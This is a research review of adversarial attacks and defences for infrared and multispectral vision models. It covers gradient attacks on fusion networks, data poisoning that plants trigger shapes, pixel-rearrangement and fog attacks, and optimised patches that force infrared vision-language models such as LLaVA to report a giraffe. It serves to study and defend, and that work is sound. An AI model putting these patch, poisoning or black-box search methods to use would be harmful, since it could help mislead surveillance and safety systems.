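Another design merges the infrared and visible images into a single picture and passes the result to an ordinary segmentation network. In *PAIF*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested this design on the same street scenes. They ran PGD on both input images for five steps, each a quarter of the budget, and backpropagated the final segmentation error through both networks. The table gives mIoU for one merging network after three kinds of training.

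| Training | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.565 | 0.179 | 0.157 |
| Standard adversarial | 0.507 | 0.328 | 0.267 |
| PAIF's adversarial | 0.518 | 0.361 | 0.314 |

Even with access to two bands, the model lost 68% of its score at 4/255, half the usual budget, when trained ordinarily. Adversarial training helped much more, but it somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images. In PAIF's version, the researchers first train the merging network on attacked images, which they computed on another network at three strengths. They then train the merging and segmentation networks together on equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

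The paper's main comparison with other methods makes PAIF look better than this, because PAIF's row combines scores from two models. The clean score, 0.565, is from the ordinarily trained model. The two attacked scores are from the adversarially trained model, which scored 0.518 on clean images.

The protection was also uneven across classes. At 8/255, intersection over union for people was 0.121 after ordinary training and 0.466 after PAIF's training. For road bumps, it was zero after both. Part of the difference may be that people stand out in thermal images, whereas a bump is often close in temperature to the surrounding road.

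Liu and colleagues also compared several ways of merging features. The most robust was an adaptive average, which weights the two images by a learned map of where each is useful, ahead of taking the maximum or using fixed weights. After standard adversarial training, three networks that merge the bands at a later stage scored 0.118 to 0.186 at 4/255, compared with 0.328 for PAIF's network. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the stage at which merging happens, but the networks differ in many other ways. All of these scores could also fall under a stronger attack, since this one ran for only five steps, the same number used in the adversarial training.

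Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A2RNet*, set the attacker a different goal, which was to spoil the merged picture. Nobody has a correct version of such a picture, so they used the output of an ordinary merging network as a reference. The attack maximises

100 · MSE(F, R) + 100 · (1 − SSIM(F, R))

where F is the merged picture, R is the reference, MSE is their mean squared difference, and SSIM is a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. The test used 20 PGD steps of 1/255 with a budget of 4/255. A2RNet itself combines adversarial training against this attack with an encoder-decoder network designed to filter out noise.

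Under attack, the mAP of a detector using A2RNet's fused images fell only slightly, from 0.805 to 0.781. In segmentation, A2RNet had an mIoU of 0.677 under attack, the highest of the eight methods tested. But LRRNet, which was not designed to resist attacks, fell only from 0.650 to 0.623. The paper applied its own adversarial settings to the other methods, which may mean that they were also trained on attacked images.

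The losses are probably small largely because the attack aimed to make the picture look worse, which doesn't necessarily make it harder to segment. PAIF lost 19% of its mIoU in this test but 30% in its own paper at the same budget, even though the attack in its own paper used a quarter as many steps. The comparison is rough because the two papers' segmentation set-ups may differ. An attacker who wants segmentation errors would do better to follow the gradient of the segmentation loss, and the A2RNet results don't show how well the model would withstand that attack.

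### Which band a model relies on

An attacker who can change only one band would like to know which one matters most to the model. Godfrey and colleagues measured this for their colour and near-infrared models with a perceptual score, based on the channel-swapping test:

PS(NIR) = (Acc − Acc_shuffled) / Acc

Acc is the model's normal accuracy, and Acc_shuffled is its accuracy with the near-infrared channels swapped between images. If accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.69, the score is (0.92 − 0.69) / 0.92 = 0.25, so the model has lost a quarter of its accuracy. The colour score is calculated the same way. The two scores need not add up to 1, and both can be low if either band alone is enough to identify the object.

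The classifiers sorted aircraft into five roles, such as fighter or large civil transport, using about 14,700 image crops from the RarePlanes satellite dataset. Early fusion relied more on colour and late fusion more on near infrared, a contrast that is fairly reliable because the researchers trained five copies of each fusion design. They trained only one segmentation model per design, to label ground, foliage, buildings, water and elevated roads in another satellite dataset, US3D. Both fusion models relied more on colour in that task.

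The researchers then applied 15 simulated corruptions, including noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, at five levels of severity. When they corrupted every channel, the aircraft classifiers all lost similar amounts of accuracy, whether they used one band or two. When they corrupted only one band, the late-fusion classifiers lost about the same amount of accuracy whichever band it was. The early-fusion classifiers lost slightly more when the corrupted band was colour, though the confidence intervals overlapped. For both segmentation models, corrupting colour alone reduced performance almost as much as corrupting every channel.

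A low perceptual score doesn't make a band safe, because these corruptions are not attacks. Suppose a model gives neighbouring near-infrared pixels weights of +0.001 and −0.001. Neighbouring pixels in natural images usually have similar values, so their contributions nearly cancel. Swapping the channel for another natural image therefore changes the output little. But an attacker can raise the pixels with positive weights and lower those with negative weights. Across a 224 by 224 channel with a budget of 8/255, this shifts the output by about 1.6. The perceptual score would not detect this weakness, but a gradient attack on that band would.

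Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated weather was also unrealistic in near infrared. Their snow was equally bright in every band, while real snow is darker in infrared. In *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations*, Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) corrected the snow and haze by making the snow 40% dimmer and the haze weaker in near infrared. The table gives mIoU on US3D, with the weather results averaged over five severities.

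| Input | No weather | Snow | Haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near infrared | 0.757 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Colour | 0.761 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Both, early fusion | 0.769 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Both, late fusion | 0.764 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Both fusion models did better than the colour-only model. In the earlier experiments, where near infrared received the full corruption, the segmentation model that used only near infrared lost more performance than any other model. Near infrared helps in bad weather because the weather disturbs it less than colour, but an attacker has no reason to perturb it less.

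### Poisoned training data

The same paper also tests data poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training data. This builds a weakness into the model's parameters, which a gradient attack would leave unchanged. The attacker later exploits the weakness with a simple trigger. The attacker needs access to the training data but doesn't need gradients or any knowledge of the model's design. An attacker could get that access if a company trained its model on satellite images from an unvetted source.

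Bishoff and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images in three ways. In two of them, they added a black line or a black square of 50 by 50 pixels and relabelled all the foliage in the image as buildings, so that the model would learn to mistake foliage for buildings whenever the shape appears. In the third, they left the labels alone and replaced the pixels of buildings with a foliage texture, so that the model would learn to label this texture as building. A real rooftop garden could have such a texture. They defined attack success rate as the share of the targeted pixels that the model labels as building.

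| Input | Line | Square | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near infrared | 92.1% | 92.8% | 88.9% |
| Colour | 92.4% | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Both, early fusion | 93.2% | 93.2% | 90.1% |
| Both, late fusion | 93.7% | 92.8% | 91.1% |

The paper acknowledges that no model was significantly more robust than the others, and its figures support this better than its conclusion that the models with both bands were the most accurate and the least robust. A fusion model has the highest attack success rate in every column, but the four models are within 0.4 percentage points of each other for the square and within 2.2 for the texture. The late-fusion model ties for the lowest rate on the square, and the texture succeeds slightly less often against the early-fusion model than against the colour model. The researchers trained five colour models to see how much clean scores vary by chance, but they give no such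 estimate for attack success.

Poisoning works well here because the model is trained on thousands of examples that pair a black square with the wrong label, and it learns this association as it would any other. The number of bands has little to do with this, and the extra band would help only if it led the model to ignore the square.

### Spectra that no surface has

A gradient attack treats every band of every pixel as a separate number. Real surfaces tie the bands together, because one material determines how much light a spot reflects at each wavelength. Suppose an attacker has two paints. The first reflects 10% of red light and 20% of near infrared, and the second reflects 50% and 60%. If reflectances average in proportion to the amounts, an equal mixture reflects 30% of red and 40% of near infrared. No mixture reflects 30% of red and only 20% of near infrared, although a software attack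 could ask for exactly that. In general, the attacker can reach only the colours

p = Σ aᵢcᵢ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ aᵢ = 1

where cᵢ is the spectrum of paint i across all the bands and aᵢ is its share of the mixture. This set is called the convex hull of the paints.

*Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (2021) limits the attacker to exterior paint and searches for mixtures that would mislead a satellite's cloud detector. In digital tests the attack posed a realistic threat, but giving the detector all of the sensor's bands seemed to offer good protection. This is the best evidence that extra bands can help, plausibly because one coat of paint has to produce the right value in every band at once, so each new band leaves fewer suitable mixtures. An attacker who edits the image file doesn't face this restriction. Practical obstacles also limited the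 study to digital evaluation, so the protection is untested outdoors.

The bands are less closely linked in a colour and thermal camera pair, because an attacker can choose a surface's colour and temperature more independently, as physical attacks on both cameras do. But heat spreads between neighbouring spots, so no ordinary surface could produce thermal noise that alternates from pixel to pixel.

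The mismatch is easiest to see in hyperspectral images, which divide the spectrum into hundreds of narrow bands. Neighbouring bands usually have similar values, so the spectrum of a real material is fairly smooth. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, found that attacks gave these smooth spectra a sawtooth shape. For example, if two neighbouring bands have values of 0.40 and 0.41, an attack with a budget of 8/255 can change them to about 0.43 and 0.38, which makes the difference between them five times as large and reverses its sign.

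The damage spreads across correlated bands and makes different materials look more alike. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the spectral angle between the average spectra of two classes, μₖ and μₗ:

θ = arccos( ⟨μₖ, μₗ⟩ / (‖μₖ‖ ‖μₗ‖) )

The angle is zero when two spectra have the same shape, whatever their brightness. In images of Pavia University in Italy, the attack reduced the average angle between meadow and the other classes from 65.0° to 49.9°. For bare soil, the average angle fell from 70.7° to 54.2°.

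After standard adversarial training, the remaining errors were concentrated in a single predicted class. The model mistook many materials for meadow in the Pavia images and for untrained grapevines in the Salinas Valley images. Adversarially trained models spread their errors more evenly on two optical satellite datasets, EuroSAT and SAT-4. The researchers attribute the difference to the large number of correlated bands in hyperspectral images. The evidence for this is limited, because the comparison uses only two optical datasets, which also differ from the hyperspectral ones in scenes and class sizes.

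Robustness varied too much between datasets and networks for the number of bands to determine it. Under a 50-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, standard adversarial training gave 75.3% accuracy on the Pavia images and 34.2% on the Houston images. On the Salinas images, six specialised networks with ordinary training had accuracies between 9.5% and 76.3% under the same attack.

The paper's first remedy gives more weight during training to classes with similar spectra and to rare classes. This raised accuracy on the Houston images from 34.2% to 52.0% under PGD. With the same attack budget, accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, rose only from 27.5% to 31.6%.

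Attackers can also make their changes smoother. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack that applies the same change throughout each small block of pixels or bands. This removes much of the sawtooth, so a defence that checks only for jagged spectra could miss it. Even a smooth spectrum may be impossible to produce with available paints.

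## Whether resistance to additive noise extends to other changes

Adversarial training, the most common defence against gradient attacks, makes infrared models much harder to fool with small pixel changes, even when the attacker uses a different gradient attack from the one used in training. The benefit does not reliably extend to other kinds of change. In the largest infrared study, adversarial training lowered detectors' scores on blurred images. Only one of the study's tests involved patches.

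### What adversarial training promises

Written as a formula, the two nested optimisations that Mądry and colleagues proposed are

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is a change from the allowed set S, and E is the average over the training images. The program reruns PGD for each batch because every parameter update changes the model's weak points.

If the inner maximum is small for an image, the loss on that image stays small under every change in S. When the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, a loss below 0.69 means that probability is above one half. So if the inner maximum is below 0.69, no change in S can make the classifier mislabel the image.

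In practice the protection is weaker than this, even inside S. PGD finds a harmful change but not necessarily the most harmful one, and a model can resist attacks on its training images better than attacks on new ones. The formula gives no guarantee for changes outside S.

### Why a patch lies outside the trained set

With a budget of 8/255, additive noise can change each pixel by at most about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A patch of 22 by 22 pixels covers only about 1% of a single-channel image of 224 by 224, but it can turn a black pixel white.

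| Measure | Noise at 8/255 | 22 × 22 patch |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 50,176 | 484 |
| Largest change to one pixel | 0.031 | 1 |
| L2 norm | 7.0 | 22 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 1,574 | 484 |

The patch is outside S because it changes individual pixels by about 32 times the limit. Its L2 norm can also be three times that of the noise. But the sum of its changes is less than a third of the sum for the noise, so a patch isn't simply stronger noise.

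Which attack does more damage depends on which parts of the image the model is most sensitive to. In a model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, the patch has the larger effect only if the average size of the weights under it is more than 3.25 times the average for the whole image. A detector probably meets this condition often, because its output for an object depends mostly on nearby pixels.

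Resistance to noise limits the damage from a patch in such a model, but only loosely. If training ensures that noise can shift the output by at most 1 point, a patch that covers all the large weights can still shift it by almost 32 points.

### Trade-offs found with ordinary images

Researchers have mostly used colour photographs and handwritten digits to study whether robustness to one type of change transfers to others. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers for 100 ImageNet classes against 32 attacks of five types, including elastic distortion. Training a model against one type did not always protect it against another, and sometimes made it more vulnerable.

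Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that such a trade-off is unavoidable in a simple statistical setting. To see why, suppose an image contains one strong clue worth 1 point towards the correct label and 100 weak clues worth 0.1 each. Noise can lower every clue by 0.2, while a patch can lower a single clue by 2. The model multiplies the strong clue by a weight a, adds the weak clues, and is right if the total is positive.

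Under noise, the strong clue falls to 0.8 and the weak clues fall to −0.1 each, so the total is 0.8a − 10, where a is the weight on the strong clue. The model is correct only if a is above 12.5. With a patch on the strong clue, the total is −a + 10, and the model is correct only if a is below 10. No value of a makes the model correct in both cases. Training against noise makes the model rely more on the strong clue, which the patch attacks.

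The problem persists in later benchmarks, which include many more attacks. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, first released in 2019 and later expanded) found that the usual robustness scores did not capture how well models handle unfamiliar attacks. In *MultiRobustBench* (2023), Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Every model did worse than random guessing in its worst case.

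These experiments apply to infrared only by analogy. The mathematical trade-off doesn't depend on the wavelength of the light, but its size depends on which features a trained model uses, and thermal images contain different features from visible-light images.

### Adversarial training on simulated infrared

*Study of Adversarial Machine Learning with Infrared Examples for Surveillance Applications* also retrained its four classifiers on mixtures of clean and PGD images. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after retraining.

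| Network and images | Clean images | PGD images |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, simulated infrared | 49 → 60 | 11 → 46 |
| Small network, colour | 55 → 75 | 10 → 50 |
| ResNet, simulated infrared | 75.8 → 83.1 | 12.2 → 69.1 |
| ResNet, colour | 92 → 94.6 | 14.6 → 85.7 |

The benefit extended to real long-wave infrared images of ships, where the small infrared network gained 11 percentage points on clean images and 40 on attacked ones, and the infrared ResNet gained 6 and 58 points, respectively.

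The increase in clean accuracy is unusual, since adversarial training normally lowers it. Extra training may explain part of the increase. This cannot be ruled out because the researchers did not give a comparison network the same retraining on clean images alone. The 85.7% for colour images under attack is also suspiciously high, given that Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on the same dataset. The attack here may have used smaller perturbations, or the researchers may have reused adversarial images computed for the original network.

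The evaluation used only PGD attacks, the same method used in training. The study therefore gives evidence that adversarial training works on single-channel images, but no evidence about whether the models resist changes outside the set used in training.

### Training with the order of thermal brightness

*Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* has much broader tests. Its method, KGAT, is based on the observation that grey values in thermal images vary with the weather, but the order of the classes by brightness often does not. People and cars may both look darker in one scene than in another, but whichever is brighter in the first scene is also brighter in the second. Small pixel changes also rarely reverse this order, because they would have to exceed the difference between the two classes' average grey values.

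Before training, the program uses the labelled boxes to calculate the average grey value of the background and of each class in every image. It then ranks these averages. During training, it does the same with the boxes that the detector predicts on the attacked image, and compares the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dₖ² / ( K(K² − 1) )

K is the number of classes that appear in both rankings, and dₖ is the difference between the two ranks of class k. Suppose the correct order is background, person, car, lamp, and the predicted boxes swap person and car. Person and car are each off by one rank, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. ρ ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical orders.

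The correlation then determines how much the image counts in training:

w_order = 1 − log(1 + 0.5ρ)

An image whose thermal order is fully correct has a weight of 0.59, one with ρ = 0.8 has a weight of 0.66, and one with a reversed order has a weight of 1.69. The detector therefore learns most from images on which its boxes give the wrong order.

Some pairs of classes have a less dependable order than others. KGAT measures the stability of a pair by counting how often each class is the brighter one across the training set:

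stability = | (images where A is brighter) − (images where B is brighter) | / (all images with both)

If people are brighter than cars in 90 images out of 100, the stability is 0.8. If each is brighter in half of the images, it is zero. The program combines the stabilities of all the pairs in an image into a score S_x between 0 and 1, which gives a second weight:

w_stability = (0.95 + 0.1·S_x)^1.1

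This weight ranges only from about 0.95 to 1.06. For each attacked image, the program multiplies the ordinary detection loss by both weights and averages the results over the batch. It treats the weights as constants because rankings change in jumps and have no useful gradient. The method does not change the detector's design or check the thermal order when the detector is in use. Training takes about 3 to 4% longer.

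### Results inside and outside the trained set

The researchers compared ordinary training, adversarial training alone and adversarial training with KGAT. PGD here is the alternating attack on class and position. CWA is a gradient attack with class-dependent weights, and DAG is another gradient attack, run for 150 steps. The other three tests are Gaussian blur with a radius of 4 pixels, salt noise with a 1% chance of altering each pixel, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 6. The table gives mAP out of 100, averaged over SSD, Faster R-CNN, YOLO-v8 and DINO.

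| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD | CWA | DAG | Blur | Salt | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3FD | Ordinary | 79.5 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 52.8 | 60.9 | 51.7 |
| M3FD | Adversarial | 60.9 | 50.1 | 47.2 | 51.4 | 37.9 | 48.3 | 45.9 |
| M3FD | With KGAT | 67.8 | 59.2 | 56.7 | 61.7 | 47.3 | 59.3 | 54.9 |
| FLIR-ADAS | Ordinary | 67.9 | 9.4 | 7.1 | 14.5 | 45.7 | 51.1 | 43.2 |
| FLIR-ADAS | Adversarial | 50.5 | 41.5 | 36.7 | 40.7 | 35.3 | 42.4 | 39.6 |
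| FLIR-ADAS | With KGAT | 58.0 | 51.0 | 45.9 | 50.4 | 43.1 | 51.6 | 48.9 |
| KAIST | Ordinary | 71.0 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 13.1 | 47.3 | 53.3 | 45.6 |
| KAIST | Adversarial | 54.5 | 44.2 | 43.8 | 43.9 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 40.7 |
| KAIST | With KGAT | 60.9 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 53.6 | 44.4 | 53.5 | 48.9 |

Adversarial training worked almost as well against CWA and DAG as against PGD. All three attacks add small computed changes to pixels, so this result shows that the protection was not specific to one method of finding those changes, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of change.

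Adversarial training alone lowered the score under both blur and salt noise in all twelve combinations of detector and dataset, compared with eight of the twelve under Gaussian noise.

Much of this loss comes from lower accuracy on clean images. The adversarially trained detectors kept a larger share of their own clean scores than ordinary ones did under Gaussian noise in ten combinations and under salt noise in eleven, but a smaller share under blur in eight. The training therefore added some resistance to noise, but not enough to make up for the lost clean accuracy, and it often reduced resistance to blur.

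The blur result differs from earlier work on colour photographs. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training helped against noise and blur but hurt against fog and changes of contrast. They argued that the training made models rely less on fine detail (high frequencies) and more on broad patterns (low frequencies), which fog and contrast changes disturb. Small, distant people in a thermal image may already have so little detail that a strong blur removes the broad pattern too, but nobody has tested this on these detectors.

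Salt noise also shows that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Altering 1% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 image, or about 500 pixels, produces a change with an L2 norm of up to 22.4, about the same as the patch in the earlier calculation. Ordinary detectors still kept roughly three quarters of their scores under salt noise, but a patch is dangerous because the attacker chooses its position and content.

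KGAT improved on adversarial training alone in every column of the results table. Compared with ordinary training, its average scores were about the same under salt noise and higher under Gaussian noise, but still lower under blur. The researchers also combined KGAT with methods that alter the detector's design. The best result came from an SSD detector with one such design, RobustDet. It matched ordinary training on clean M3FD images (71.6 against 71.3) and beat it under blur (48.6 against 47.6), salt noise (63.8 against 50.1) and Gaussian noise (58.8 against 40.9), but its PGD score was only 37.6.

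The two infrared-specific models, EFLNet and InfMAE, were tested only on M3FD and only with SALC, another method that combines adversarial training with a design change.

| Model | Training | Clean | PGD | CWA | DAG | Blur | Salt | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFLNet | Ordinary | 88.1 | 6.4 | 12.7 | 2.1 | 33.0 | 53.5 | 65.9 |
| EFLNet | SALC | 80.2 | 63.6 | 60.3 | 61.6 | 46.3 | 54.3 | 64.3 |
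| EFLNet | SALC with KGAT | 82.6 | 66.1 | 64.5 | 65.3 | 50.0 | 58.2 | 65.4 |
| InfMAE | Ordinary | 84.7 | 12.7 | 12.4 | 17.5 | 58.8 | 49.8 | 44.8 |
| InfMAE | SALC | 76.3 | 67.1 | 61.0 | 70.9 | 69.1 | 50.8 | 46.7 |
| InfMAE | SALC with KGAT | 80.4 | 68.9 | 64.6 | 75.1 | 64.3 | 54.4 | 50.9 |

Here SALC raised the blur scores of both models, but adding KGAT lowered InfMAE's blur score from 69.1 to 64.3. Whether resistance to additive noise extends to blur therefore depends on the model and the training method as well as the infrared data.

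The patch test applied the adversarial infrared patches attack to pedestrian images from FLIR-ADAS. It included only people the detector had already found with high confidence, so average precision started at 100%. It fell to about 25.6% for a YOLO-v8 detector trained with SALC and to 35.6% with KGAT added. The attack succeeded 65.6% of the time against the KGAT version, which had scored 52.9 under PGD noise on the same dataset, compared with 63.6 on clean images. The two tests use different images and measures, but the detector had much less protection against patches than against noise.

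### Whether the thermal order explains KGAT's gains

The gains from KGAT are large, but the experiments don't isolate their cause. The method gives more weight to images the detector does badly on, which might help regardless of the thermal order. With YOLO-v8 on M3FD, the order weight raised the PGD score from 55.9 to 67.1, and the stability weight raised it only to 68.8. Another weighting method, CWAT, which uses no thermal information, reached 62.2. A better control would keep KGAT's formula but shuffle the thermal ranks between images.

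The results on KAIST also leave room for doubt. The dataset labels only people, so there is one relation to learn, between people and the background, and ρ can only be 1 or −1. The researchers argue that KGAT helps more when a dataset has more classes, and their DINO example fits this. But adding KGAT to plain adversarial training of YOLO-v8 raised the average score over clean images and all eight tests by 10.8 on KAIST and by 9.9 on M3FD, which has six classes.

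The paper includes a proof that the order weight makes predictions more consistent with the true thermal order. The proof assumes that training with the weight improves detection most for classes that stand out from the background. This assumption is close to the conclusion, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof. However, the researchers chose which saved version of each model to report partly by its score under the alternating PGD attack, which weakens the experimental evidence.

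KGAT also depends on objects keeping the same order of brightness outside the training data. The researchers acknowledge that hot objects covering large areas, or extreme air temperatures, could reverse this order. For example, a person may be brighter than the road on a cool night but darker than it on a hot afternoon.

### Moving pixels that are already there

An attacker can also leave most pixels untouched and change a few completely. Pomponi, Dántoni and colleagues (2023), in *Rearranging Pixels Is a Powerful Black-Box Attack*, do this by copying pixels from one place in an image to another. Their black-box attack, Pixle, picks a small block of neighbouring pixels and copies each to a random position. It keeps the change that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label and continues from there. The white-box version, Wixle, uses the gradient to choose pixels that matter to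 the model and copies them over pixels that matter less.

One successful attack on a near-infrared scene altered 32 pixels, about 0.02% of the 420 by 420 image. Even if all 32 had changed from black to white, the L2 norm of the change would be 5.7, while noise at 8/255 could reach 13.2. Although its total size is modest, the attack lies outside the noise set because each altered pixel changes too much. It also introduces no grey values that the image did not already contain, so a check for unusual values would miss it.

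The Wixle attack succeeded on every colour and near-infrared image it was used on, against both classifiers that the researchers trained on paired scenes. The near-infrared models were harder to fool with older attacks that insert coloured pixels or lines. The dataset has only 477 scenes, and a tenth of them formed the test set, so the near-infrared figures come from fewer than 50 images.

An attack on one band usually affected the other only if it moved many pixels. When Pomponi and colleagues moved one pixel at a time, the same moves had no effect on the paired image. Moving 10% of the pixels at each step fooled the other band's model more often, which they attribute to a greater chance of also hitting sensitive pixels in that band.

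The researchers also trained models on rearranged images. To save time, they moved 5% to 40% of each image's pixels at once instead of searching for the most harmful moves. On near-infrared scenes, this training lowered Pixle's success rate and completely stopped an attack that recolours five pixels. On CIFAR-10's colour photographs, Pixle succeeded as often as before but needed about five times as many attempts and changed more than three times as many pixels.

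Training on one kind of sparse change therefore gave some protection against others. For colour photographs, it also reduced errors under all of the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity except the most severe fog. The improvement was greatest for corruptions that act on single pixels and smaller for blur and fog, which mix neighbouring ones. Some of the improvement may have come from the 20 extra rounds of training, because the comparison model was the same network before those rounds. The researchers did not run the corruption tests on near-infrared images or test attacks that slightly change every pixel, which they left for later work.

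### Fog optimised to mislead

Fog is a smooth change that affects the whole image. Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, use software to add fog to colour aerial photographs and adjust its pattern to mislead a classifier. Their attack, FogFool, generates a natural-looking pattern by adding six layers of smooth random noise, each with half the strength and twice the spatial frequency of the one before. It then blends this pattern, C, with the image:

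x_adv = 0.4·x + 0.48·C + 0.12

The image keeps only 40% of its contrast, and a pixel can change by up to 0.6, or 19 times a budget of 8/255. The attack then adjusts C in 20 gradient steps of 1/255, lightly smoothing the pattern after each step.

Most of the visible change is ordinary fog. At this density, most of the classifiers kept over 90% of their clean accuracy with an unoptimised fog pattern. Apart from the smoothing, the 20 steps can change C by at most 20/255 and the image by at most 9.6/255. The part of the attack that misleads the model is therefore close in size to standard additive noise, but it is smoother and acts on an image with much less contrast.

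FogFool fooled eight ordinary classifiers in 96.8% of attempts on one dataset and nearly 100% on another, but PGD did equally well or slightly better. FogFool had a clearer advantage when the researchers computed the fog on three models and tested it on five others. It then succeeded in 83.7% of attempts on the larger dataset, against 76.3% for the best alternative, but led by only one percentage point on the smaller one. These comparisons somewhat favour FogFool, because its perturbations have no fixed size limit and its success rates include any errors that plain fog would have caused.

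Smoothing the attacked images, a common defence against noise, weakened FogFool much less than PGD. On one classifier, PGD still succeeded 23.8% of the time and FogFool 68.3%. The gap was smaller with JPEG compression on another classifier, at 21.6% for PGD and 30.1% for FogFool. A defence that removes fine noise can therefore fail against a smooth change. Zhuang and colleagues attacked only classifiers with ordinary training, so it is unknown whether adversarial training would fail too. The earlier finding that adversarial training makes models more sensitive to natural fog suggests that it might.

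All of this applies to infrared only by analogy. The blending formula pushes pixels towards white, as fog does in a colour photograph. In a thermal image, fog would push pixels towards the grey value for the air temperature, which could be dark, because the droplets emit radiation at roughly that temperature. Haze is also weaker in near infrared than in visible light, so a fair test would need a separate fog model for each band.

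Changes in camera gain are a more common threat to thermal models, and none of these studies tested them. Suppose the 256 grey levels of an image span 30 K, and the camera stretches them over 40 K when a hot engine enters the scene. An object 15 K above the bottom of the range drops from about grey level 128 to 96, although its temperature has not changed. This shift of 32 levels is four times the usual attack budget. The order of the classes by grey level stays the same, so KGAT might help more than ordinary adversarial training here. Rescaling the existing images could test this.

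## Patches pasted into infrared images by software

An attacker who can compute a model's gradients can paste a small patch into a stored infrared image and make the model report an object that isn't there. The clearest evidence comes from 2026 studies of infrared vision-language models, which label thermal images, write captions for them or answer questions about them. The attack succeeds much less often when the attacker has no gradients or reuses the patch on a different model. Some of the damage may come from the patch covering part of the image rather than from its pattern, and not every study controls for this.

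### How the optimisation works

A program computes a patch by repeating a loop. It chooses a region of an image, applies simulated transformations to the patch (such as rotation or a change of brightness), pastes the patch into the region and runs the model. It then measures how far the output is from what the attacker wants, changes the patch to reduce this loss, and starts again. With access to gradients, each update is

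p ← clip( p − η · ∇ₚ L( f( (1 − M)·x + M·t(p) ) ) )

Here p is the patch, x is the image, M is the mask that marks the region, t is a random transformation, f is the model and η is the step size. The clip function keeps every value between black and white. The loop usually ends when the attack succeeds or after a fixed number of steps.

If x is always the same image, the result is a patch for that image only. To make a universal patch, the program averages the loss over many images. Universal patches are harder to find, but they suit an attacker who cannot know exactly what the camera will record. Someone who edits stored images can skip the transformations, because the patch will appear exactly where and how the program pasted it.

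### How much freedom the pattern has

A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 values an attacker can set. Infrared studies usually allow far fewer. *InfraPatch* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses one grey channel and copies it into the model's three input channels, which leaves 2,500 values.

*InfraQR* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a pattern that resembles a QR code. The pattern has 21 by 21 cells, but three 7 by 7 corner squares are fixed, so the attacker chooses only 294 grey values. A penalty of p(1 − p) on each grey value p, which is largest at mid-grey and zero at the extremes, pushes the cells towards black or white.

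Smooth shapes further reduce the number of values the attacker has to set. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Universal Curved-Grid Patch (UCGP), a patch of black curved lines on a 5-by-5 grid. The attacker switches each of the 25 cells on or off and sets how far each of the 60 edges bends, for 85 values in total.

With so few numbers, an attacker can manage without gradients. Differential evolution, the method behind UCGP's search, keeps a population of candidate patches and builds new ones from the differences between them:

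trial = a + F · (b − c)

Here a, b and c are three patches from the population, each written as a list of numbers, and F controls the size of the change. The program mixes some of the trial's numbers into an existing patch, tests the result on the model, and keeps whichever version scores better. UCGP uses 50 candidates and 100 generations, or roughly 5,000 trials, each tested on a batch of images.

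This kind of search becomes much harder as the number of values grows. When the UCGP search set every pixel separately, its success rate against one classifier fell from 94.3% to 30.3%. A smooth shape therefore helps a black-box attacker, even though it rules out most of the patterns a gradient attack could use. UCGP still needs the vectors from the model's image encoder, which a commercial service would not normally provide, so it isn't a full black-box attack.

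### Forcing a chosen answer

Most of the classifiers in these studies belong to the CLIP family. Like ImageBind, they pick the label whose text vector is closest to the image's vector. Captioning and question-answering models such as BLIP-2 and LLaVA pass the output of an image encoder to a language model, so a patch that misleads the encoder can affect classification, captioning and question answering. The researchers start with models trained on ordinary images and adapt them to infrared.

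InfraPatch tries to make every model report a giraffe. For classifiers, the loss mainly rewards a high probability for the giraffe label. For captioning models, it rewards the phrase "a giraffe", and for LLaVA, it rewards the answer "yes" to the question of whether the image contains a giraffe. The program tests up to five random positions for 10 steps each. If none succeeds, it continues from the most promising position for up to 290 more steps.

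The patch covers about 5% of the image. The test set has 300 colour photographs in 30 categories that an image generator translated into an infrared style. Hu and colleagues excluded images that a classifier already misclassified or in which a model already reported a giraffe. The attack succeeded on 91% to 100% of the remaining images for four classifiers, 86% to 96% for three captioning models, 95% for OpenFlamingo's short answers and 100% for two versions of LLaVA.

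They ran further comparisons on one model per task. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Patch | CLIP, classification | BLIP-2, captioning | LLaVA-1.5, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfraPatch | 95.2 | 86.0 | 100 |
| Optimised at one random position | 88.5 | 75.7 | 99.9 |
| Best adapted infrared attack | 9.7 | 7.0 | 14.7 |
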